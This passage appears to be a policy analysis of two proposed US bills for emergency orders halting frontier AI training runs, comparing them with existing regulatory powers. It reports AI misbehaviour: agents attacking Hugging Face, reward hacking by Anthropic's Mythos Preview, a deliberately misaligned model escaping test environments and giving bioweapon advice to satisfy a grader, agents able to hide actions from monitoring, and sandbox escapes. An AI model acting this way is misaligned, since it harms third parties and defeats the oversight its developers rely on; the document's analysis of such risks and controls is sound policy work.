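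A similar argument could arise over the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill. OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal evaluation, using an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). OpenAI could say that the breach was part of a test, and DHS could answer that the test ended when the agents attacked a real company, because the bill's definition of red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment. Even if DHS won that argument, OpenAI could still point out that the model had no outside users.

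### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce stops a training run with a provisional order. The developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day, and the Secretary uses all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Step | Ordinary court review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the order, which binds it immediately | Closed |
| 3 | The Secretary sends Congress a copy by this date | Closed |
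| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing | Closed |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the developer's challenge | Closed |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order | Opens only if there is a final order |
| 55 | If the developer sued on day 45, the court has set a schedule | Open |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding | Open |

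A provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing, whichever comes first. If a developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and so would have to issue a final order by day 38.

If the Secretary misses the deadline for the decision, the developer benefits, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided and the provisional order expires on day 45. The Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order against the same activity. FAA emergency orders have no such safeguard.

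The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing a provisional order. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but judges would probably look to the NRC's long use of the phrase. The developer must receive all the information the Secretary relied on, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. Under that rule, the wind farm developers would have received the secret report that only the judge saw. A Secretary whose best evidence came from an intelligence source could have to either disclose that evidence or rely on something weaker.

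The main weakness of the hearing is that the Secretary could both issue the order and rule on it. The bill allows the Secretary to appoint a hearing officer but does not require it, and it does not address the officer's independence from the department. A grounded pilot, by contrast, can appeal to the NTSB.

A developer that has fixed the problem can use a shorter process to apply to have the order rescinded. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if the activity no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order must state the conditions for lifting it.

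Final orders have a weaker time limit than provisional ones. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts, but the facts need not have changed. A training run could therefore stay stopped for years if the danger persisted, although the developer could challenge each renewal in court.

Several of these rules resemble older law. The NRC also uses the adequate evidence standard, *SEC v. Sloan* stopped successive trading suspensions on the same facts, and section 113(h) of the Superfund law delays court review. Trahan's office does not attribute any of the rules to these sources in its summary.

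### An order that no court may ever review

Under the bill, a provisional order is not final agency action, and courts have no ordinary power to review one until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, courts never gain that power. The exception that allowed Samuel Sloan to contest expired trading suspensions would not allow review, because it cannot restore jurisdiction that Congress has removed.

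If idle computing costs the developer $5 million a day, a 45-day provisional order would cost it $225 million without a judge deciding whether the Secretary was right. A Secretary with weak evidence would therefore have a reason not to follow it with a final order. The public might not hear of the provisional order, since the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders. However, the Secretary must send Congress every order and a report twice a year.

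A narrow exception would let a court hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. General Electric brought that kind of challenge to the Superfund law and lost. A developer that accepted the law but thought the Secretary had misread its test results would have to wait for court review.

The sponsors could defend the bar by arguing that 45 days is short and that a judge might let a dangerous run resume before understanding the evidence. The wind farm cases weaken this argument, since judges ruled on all five suspensions in under 45 days. Congress could let a developer go to court as soon as the Secretary rules after the hearing, or allow a lawsuit after a provisional order has lapsed. The second change would not delay any emergency response.

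A developer that disobeyed a provisional order might be unable to argue in its defense that the order was unlawful. The Superfund law lets a company make that argument when the government sues. The FRONTIER Act appears to block it, because the bill allows review of a provisional order only in a separate lawsuit after a final order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who could not contest wartime price rules at their criminal trial, but they could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court. If a provisional order lapsed without a final order, the developer would have had no such opportunity, and punishing it would raise a serious due process problem.

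### Five days for an answer and no end date

The AI Kill Switch Act has a much faster first stage. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the department must decide within five days. If it doesn't respond, the bill treats the request as denied. An order served at noon on a Monday could therefore remain in force after its only internal review by the following Monday, without any official having responded in writing to the company's objections.

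Two days is also very little time to answer a technical accusation. The FAA gives a certificate holder the same two days to contest an emergency finding, but then provides a full hearing within weeks. DHS would have to give the company a hearing only if it wanted to impose a penalty.

The company can, however, go to court much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. It can petition the D.C. Circuit at any point in the first 60 days without asking DHS first. The bill doesn't bar the judges from suspending the order while they consider the case, but it sets no deadline for their ruling. If DHS has denied a petition by not responding, the judges will also have little reasoning to review.

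The order has no expiry date, and nothing requires DHS to lift it once the danger has passed. This would matter more when a company had spent months repairing its system than when the shutdown was brief and followed an accident. Under *Barchi*, a company whose system stayed shut down for months without a hearing would have a strong constitutional complaint.

Lieu's bill has stronger provisions for checking compliance than the FRONTIER Act. After a company confirms that it has complied, DHS must verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. The company must also preserve the model's weights and its operating data, which would help investigators find out what went wrong. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department no inspectors, so the department would have to rely on the verification organisations, whistleblowers or the developer's word.

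### Checkpoints, copies and cloud providers

The FRONTIER Act is written to keep developers from avoiding an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order extends to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by reinforcement learning or by merging it with another model. It also extends to a model developed after the order if the training relied substantially on the named model's answers, weights or internal workings.

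These rules cover the named model and models derived from it, but they may not cover earlier checkpoints. Suppose the Secretary names the model as it stood on day 60 of a run, and the developer loads the checkpoint from day 40 and trains it in a different direction. The new model might fall outside the order because it derives from a version that predates the named model. The Secretary could close this gap by naming every saved checkpoint in the order, but would first need to know which ones exist.

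The rule on derived models covers only those "developed after service of the order", so a developer could argue that it excludes a second model already in training on the first one's answers. The Secretary could add that model by amending the order.

An order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and acts with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud company that kept supplying chips for a run after learning of the order could break the law. An independent rival that trained its own model on the suspended model's answers would not normally be bound. To stop several companies, the Secretary would need evidence about each one, because each order names the frontier developer it applies to.

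### One legal route for federal officials

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately to block it.

This would prevent a repeat of the June 2026 letter if fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for it. But Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. If a future Secretary gave only that reason, the developer would have to persuade a judge that fear of a catastrophe was also a substantial part of the reason. A judge could find this hard to determine, especially if the government withheld its evidence.

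The clause could also apply to actions that nobody regards as abuses. A contracting officer who stopped work on a government AI project because the model seemed catastrophically dangerous might have to wait for the Secretary of Commerce. The clause also conflicts with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, because the FRONTIER Act overrides any other law that does not expressly refer to section 8, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both, a company could challenge a DHS shutdown order by arguing that officials wanted to prevent an imminent catastrophe as well as respond to an incident. Adding a reference to section 8 to Lieu's bill would solve this.

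Section 9 would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. It does not list emergency shutdowns, so a state might still be able to create its own power to order one.

### Penalties and the right to a jury

Disobeying an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. For a large developer, the threat of prison may matter more than the fines, because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves.

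The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the civil penalties. In the same lawsuit, the judge would have to grant an injunction if the government showed that someone had violated the order or was about to. Judges normally also ask whether the harm is irreparable and whether another remedy would be enough. Removing those questions would make it faster to stop a training run whose developer refused to comply.

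Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would impose the penalties itself, after notice and a hearing. The maximum is $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations. These penalties could be open to challenge under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which limits agencies' power to impose civil penalties without a jury trial.

The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in many civil cases, entitled him to a jury in federal court. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a money penalty meant to punish is the kind of remedy courts of law traditionally imposed, and that the SEC's accusation closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim.

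A developer could easily make the first part of that argument. Roberts treated the SEC's penalty as punishment partly because its size depended on factors such as previous violations, and Lieu's bill would require DHS to consider those too, along with the company's culpability. The second part would be harder, because obeying an order to shut down an AI system looks like a new kind of duty. Roberts distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court had let an agency impose penalties under a workplace safety law, on the ground that the law created duties unknown to traditional courts. DHS might win, but it would face years of litigation over its penalties.

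*Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, so it does not cast doubt on the shutdown order itself. If DHS could not collect penalties, it could still ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FRONTIER Act and requiring the government to sue for penalties. A jury could then decide whether the developer had disobeyed an order, but under the FRONTIER Act it could not reconsider whether a final order was valid.

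### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a related power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

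The procedure is closer to an American product recall than to an emergency order. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue and can make a company's promises binding instead of restricting the model. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a measure, but in an urgent case the Commission can shorten or skip this step and hear the company afterwards. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a measure.

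The Commission's power to restrict or recall applies to models on the market. The EU AI Act generally excludes research and development before a model's release, so Article 93 would be a doubtful basis for halting a first training run. The FRONTIER Act goes considerably further by covering development and internal use.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

Lieu says that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions, and that the government needs a clear process for stopping a system that goes wrong. His office described the use of export law in June as awkward. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law requires the largest companies to be able to shut their systems down. A company without that ability could not comply with an emergency shutdown order, and Lieu's bill would require companies to maintain it in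 advance. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI, supported the bill but said more work was needed.

Obernolte and his Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin defend the FRONTIER Act as targeted. Franklin said it focuses on the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill had five original cosponsors.

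Most public criticism has concerned state law, not emergency orders. Obernolte and Trahan drew the bill from their broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should not pass the earlier draft because it overrode too much state law and gave federal officials too little power. Section 8 may partly address the complaint about federal power. Industry groups have the opposite worry. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned in March that overly restrictive rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

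The Hugging Face breach led to calls for a stronger bill. In August, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted the FRONTIER Act to include language on keeping models contained, and he wanted a committee to start amending the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026. Lieu's bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and he wanted it passed before the Congress ended. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill could get a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

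The next Congress may want a different bill. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects some openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

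On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If officials could use that power without an imminent catastrophe, they could act on a weakness before it became an emergency. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

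Democrat Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed a bigger change. AI companies would need federal charters, which they would have to renew every ten years, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. A charter would be a form of licence, so the government could suspend it and use the inspectors to check that the company had stopped.

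## What the cases share and what changes when the target is a training run

Congress could assemble an emergency power over AI from parts of existing laws. The table lists orders that bind the recipient before a hearing, with the two House bills at the end. It leaves out household goods because the CPSC normally holds the hearing first. "None" in the last column means the law provides no compensation for lost income, although some recipients can claim legal fees.

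| Order | Trigger | Evidence | Duration cap | Reviewer | Deadline for review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-officer suspension | A charge of dishonesty and a threat to depositors or public confidence | The formal charge | None | The banking agency | Hearing in 30 days, decision within 60 more | None |
| Is-informed letter | Risk that foreign military intelligence obtains an item | No stated standard | None | Commerce Under Secretary | None | None |
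| NRC order | Hazard or wilful violation | Adequate evidence | None | Judges inside the NRC | About 15 days, as a target | None |
| FAA certificate order | Safety emergency | The FAA's finding | None | NTSB | 5 days on the emergency, 60 on the charges | None |
| FAA fleet grounding | Safety emergency or unsafe design | The FAA's finding | None | Federal appeals court | None | None |
| Railway, hazardous cargo and pipeline orders | Emergency or imminent hazard | Officials' finding | 30 days if review is unfinished, but the Secretary can extend | Transportation Department | The same 30 days | None |
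| Truck and bus orders | Violation posing an imminent hazard | Officials' finding | None | Transportation Department | 10 days | None |
| SEC trading suspension | Public interest and protection of investors | The SEC's opinion | 10 business days | The SEC or a federal appeals court | None | None |
| FDA food order | Company will not recall food that may cause serious harm | Reasonable probability | None | The FDA | Hearing in 2 days, no deadline to decide | None |
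| FDA device order | Device may cause serious harm or death | Reasonable probability | None | The FDA | Hearing in 10 days | None |
| Superfund order | Possible imminent and substantial endangerment | EPA's finding | None | Federal court, after EPA sues or the work is done | None | Cleanup costs, if the order was wrong |
| Clean Water Act order | Violation of the Act | EPA's finding | None | Federal court | None | None |
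| Clean Air Act order | Present and substantial endangerment | Evidence that the danger exists now | 60 days unless the government sues | Federal court | Government must sue by day 60 | None |
| DEA suspension | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Substantial likelihood of an immediate threat | None | The DEA or a federal court | None fixed | None |
| Stop-work order | The government's own needs | None required | 90 days | Contracting officer | None fixed | Extra costs and time |
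| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then adequate evidence at a hearing | 45 days | Secretary of Commerce | 30 days from the request | None |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days, renewable | Federal trial court | None for the ruling | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | An incident outside testing | No stated standard | None | DHS or the D.C. Circuit | 5 days at DHS, none in court | None |

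### What makes up for weak evidence

Most of these laws let officials act on their own finding, but several balance that power with a time limit, outside review or payment. The SEC needs only an opinion, but its order ends after ten business days. EPA can close a refinery without a hearing, but must go to court within 60 days to keep it closed. The FAA can ground a charter company on untested charges, but a separate agency must rule on them within 60 days. A contracting officer can pause work without evidence of danger, but the government pays for the pause.

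Other powers allow orders that rest on weak evidence, last a long time and are reviewed slowly. A Superfund order can last for years before a judge reviews it, and the courts have accepted this mainly because the recipient can refuse to obey and wait for EPA to sue. Fleet groundings have no end date either, but they treat every operator of the aircraft alike. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied to one company and had neither justification.

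It also matters who loses if the reviewer is late, because a deadline protects the recipient far better when missing it ends the order. An order under the Clean Air Act lapses if the government misses its deadline, and so does a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. But if the NTSB is late, the company stays grounded, and if DHS doesn't answer a petition under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company loses.

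By these measures, the FRONTIER Act's provisional order resembles the better-designed laws, except that it lets the Secretary review his own decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the June letter. It lets the company go to court at once, but the court has no deadline and may take months.

### Finding out about the danger

All these powers assume that officials know about the danger. The 2026 incidents suggest that learning of it could take longer than reviewing the order. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. That is longer than an emergency FAA case, which takes at most 70 days from the order to the final decision.

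The 84 days include the time before anyone noticed and the time it took to report. A reporting deadline shortens only the second delay, so the first needs a different remedy. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives allows 15 days from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If that rule had covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it.

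To notice problems sooner, developers have to monitor more of what their models do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all training and inference in which models used tools. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. If staff can't rule out a serious breach in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly admits that the company had generally checked only a sample of its records of high-risk evaluations, and only afterwards.

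An official outside the company has far less information, because there is no resident inspector and no licence file, so the government has relied on whatever other means were available. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners in the same month as the letter to Anthropic. A request can work quickly, but it gives officials no right to see what happens inside the company afterwards.

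Public statements are a poor substitute for inspection. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, because Anthropic had paused only part of its training, but nobody could have learned about that pause from the first statement.

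The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would be the closest equivalent to resident inspectors. They would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But they would have to alert the Secretary only to an imminent catastrophic risk, so they might not urgently report a lesser but serious weakness. Trahan's planned revision could help by adding audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau and colleagues). Outsiders are least likely to see that work because it happens inside the company.

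### Warning signs during training

A regulator with full access would still have to interpret what it saw. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that their Mythos Preview model, then being trained with reinforcement learning, was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a measure meant to reward honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

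Nobody could have shown from those notes alone that the model might kill 50 people, so they would hardly have supported an order under the FRONTIER Act. Yet Anthropic has evidence that reward hacking can lead to more dangerous behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model practises. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

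This was one company's experiment, with simulated targets and an unusual concentration of flawed tasks. Still, it suggests that the condition of the training environments would be a better trigger for an order than proof of what a model is trying to do. The NRC acted on similar grounds in 1979, when it closed five reactors over faulty earthquake calculations, before any pipe had failed. An order could require a developer to stop using specified environments until it had fixed them, while allowing the rest of the run to continue.

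Even this evidence could be disputed. During a review in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In other cases, its staff had wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. A regulator that treated every flag as adequate evidence would constantly stop runs, so it would need a way to distinguish broken tasks from dangerous ones.

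### How developers paused and restarted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that a developer can stop training and start again. The table combines the companies' accounts with two news reports, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Developer and date | What it stopped or undid | For how long | How it restarted |
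|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | The last three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | Not stated | From an earlier checkpoint, with changed environments |
| Anthropic, from April | All changes to the environments it used for training | About a month | It re-certified every environment it had fixed |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work first, under stricter controls |
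| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | After it had put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | With an automated monitor; some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models | 11 days | After teams of AI agents had tested its defences and it had fixed the flaws they found |

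Most of these pauses were partial. Work on OpenAI's customer products continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The developers also chose when and how to stop. OpenAI went through its paused work one task at a time to decide what could safely resume. A company that receives an order without warning has less chance to prepare, but the FRONTIER Act would require each order to include a timeline for compliance. A few hours would normally be enough to save a checkpoint.

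A full checkpoint contains the model's weights and the running figures that the training program uses to size its next adjustments. A run restarted from one can continue much as if it had never stopped, losing only the work done since the last save. Developers can also use checkpoints to undo training. In the February case, Anthropic had kept a copy from before the model learned the bad behaviour and could go back to it.

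If a training run has already produced a dangerous model, halting the run leaves that model saved in the latest checkpoint. An order might therefore also need to require the developer to lock up that checkpoint, and to restart from an older one if the faulty training cannot be corrected. Deleting the checkpoint would remove the danger more surely, but the developer could not get its work back if officials turned out to be wrong.

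### What a pause costs

OpenAI has said only that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate does not include the cost of stopping training.

If leaving a run's chips idle costs $5 million a day, an 11-day pause costs $55 million and a two-week pause costs $70 million. These costs halve if the developer finds other work for half the chips. The developer may also lose sales if its next model comes out late, but that loss is much harder to estimate.

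The safeguards needed for a restart can cost as much as the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it monitors. If $3 million of the $5 million a day pays for such inference, monitoring costs $600,000 a day, or $60 million over a 100-day run, which is more than the 11-day pause costs. A developer might therefore object more to the conditions for lifting an order than to the order itself.

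### What an order would have to name

A grounded aircraft is easy to identify, but a suspended training run can move to other computers, continue from an older copy or carry on under a new name. The FRONTIER Act already extends an order to modified models and to many models trained on the suspended one, but covering anything else depends on the Secretary describing it accurately.

| What to name | What the developer could otherwise do | Evidence of compliance |
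|---|---|---|
| The run, by its starting model, purpose and computers | Restart it as a different project | Power use and network traffic at the data centre |
| Every saved checkpoint | Resume from a copy that the order does not mention | An inventory of files and a log of who opened them |
| Successor models | Use the suspended model's answers to train another | Records of where training data came from |
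| Internal use | Let staff or AI agents use the model for research | Logs of the model's answers and actions |
| Rented computing | Move the run to a cloud company | The cloud company's billing and usage records |
| Overseas sites | Move the run to a foreign data centre | Chip-location checks and inspections that the host country allows |

The order should identify the checkpoints by digital fingerprint as well as by name. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. An inspector could use it to confirm that a stored checkpoint was the one the developer had on the day of the order, but not to find a hidden second copy.

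### Checking that a run has stopped

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data, so a complete shutdown should be obvious from a data centre's power use and network traffic. A partial halt, in which training stops but chips keep answering customers' questions, is harder to confirm. Answering questions also uses power, and reinforcement learning looks similar because the model spends much of its time producing answers. An inspector would need the developer's records to tell training from customer use.

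Those records may be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. If the danger is that a model might evade its developer's control, an inspector shouldn't rely only on logs the model might also evade. Power readings and a cloud company's bills would provide a separate check.

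The AI Kill Switch Act would require DHS to check compliance but would rarely apply to a training run. The FRONTIER Act would apply to training runs, but its section on emergency orders does not require anyone to check compliance. Congress could combine the two by sending the verification organisations to confirm each halt and giving them access to power and cloud records.

Overseas computing would remain the hardest part to check. DHS could investigate abroad only as far as the applicable law allowed, and American inspectors cannot simply enter a foreign data centre. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. That would help officials find a large group of chips, but not determine what the chips are computing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted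 chips through overseas data centres. An American developer that moved a suspended run abroad would be a different problem, although a court in Washington would still have jurisdiction over its executives.

### Fines and a leading developer's revenue

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. The figure is an unaudited projection of recent sales over a full year.

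The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day would be 5.6% of daily revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million would be 11.2%. A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million under the FRONTIER Act, which is two and a half days' revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted the run and the internal use of the model as separate violations.

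A developer with heavy costs would feel the penalty more than these percentages suggest, because they are shares of revenue, not profit. But a developer deciding whether to disobey would compare the penalty with what it expected to lose by stopping. If it thought a 45-day delay would cost it 2% of a year's revenue, or $1.3 billion, paying $450 million in penalties would be cheaper.

A fixed maximum fine is also far heavier for a small developer than for a large one. A developer with revenue of $100 million a year earns about $274,000 a day, so a single day's fine of $10 million would exceed a month's revenue. The European Union avoids this by tying its maximum fine to revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, a fine of 3% could reach $1.95 billion, equal to 195 days of fines at the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

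Executives could also face prison under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the AI Kill Switch Act. The AI Kill Switch Act is further weakened by a clause under which a minor breach, or one caused by a technical defect, would not be a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose system kept running because of a software fault could try to use that clause, even though 30 days is a long time for a dangerous system to stay on.

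### Why these laws could transfer

A training run is in some ways a better target for an emergency order than a reactor or an airline, because its owner can stop it safely and save almost all the work. The two developers' voluntary pauses are practical evidence of this, which officials did not have a year earlier.

The developers' own rules also support acting on limited evidence. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity when they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, a lower standard than adequate evidence. OpenAI can lift its pause as soon as it learns more, so the comparison doesn't justify a 45-day order on the same evidence. But it suggests that an order lasting a few days, with a fast review, would require little more of a developer than its own rules do.

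Rapid progress strengthens the argument for halting a training run before the hearing. If training continues during a 60-day hearing, the judge will examine evidence about a model that has since changed. The developer may have fixed the fault, or the model may have become much more dangerous. Halting the run keeps the model as it was when officials raised their concern, so both sides can test the same checkpoint.

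Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the whole industry as soon as possible. A law with published triggers and end dates could be one such mechanism. Anthropic's support for the general idea does not mean it would accept a particular order against its own training run.

### Why they might not

Officials may not know when it is safe to restart. An airline can fly a grounded aircraft again once it has fitted an approved part, but nobody has an equivalent fix for a misbehaving model. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after introducing stricter requirements. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training again.

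During that second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to The Tribune, the agents found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed. The exercise was probably worth the 11 days, but it showed that the August repairs had left serious weaknesses in place. A regulator that had approved the August restart would probably have missed them too.

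Tests of the models have similar limits. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby to see whether they would attack those instead. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but it comes from the developer's own test, which was built around an attack that had already happened. An official deciding whether to lift an order would want to know how the model behaves in situations nobody has thought to test.

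The longer a review takes, the less a suspension may achieve, because other developers keep improving their models. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having "High" hacking ability. Less than seven months later, on 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached "Critical", the next level. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a single final order could last 135 days, more than half that time. By the end, the suspended model might be weaker than models already on sale, in which case the order would be preventing very little. A review as long as Amazon's recall case, which took three and a half years, would span several generations of models.

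The most serious objection may be that halting only one developer lets another reach the same danger first. Suppose developer A is 60 days ahead of developer B, and both train their models in the same dangerous way. If officials stop A for 135 days, B reaches the same danger in 60 days and is 75 days ahead when A resumes. The order has delayed the danger by two months and put a different company in charge of it. But if the danger comes from a fault that only A has, the same order removes it, and A loses its lead because of its own mistake.

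The 2026 incidents suggest a shared danger. Axios reported in August that every major AI developer had disclosed recent cyber incidents. Anthropic tested its deliberately misaligned model in a simulation based partly on the Hugging Face attack and saw similar behaviour. This kind of comparison let the FAA extend the MD-11 grounding to the DC-10, though here it does not prove that the companies' runs have the same fault. Anthropic could make the comparison only because OpenAI had voluntarily shared the details.

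The FRONTIER Act requires evidence about each developer, so Congress would need to grant something closer to the pipeline power for one order to halt every American run with the same fault. Even then, the order would not bind independent foreign developers. If one of them was 60 days behind, a 45-day halt would leave the American companies ahead, but a 90-day halt would not.
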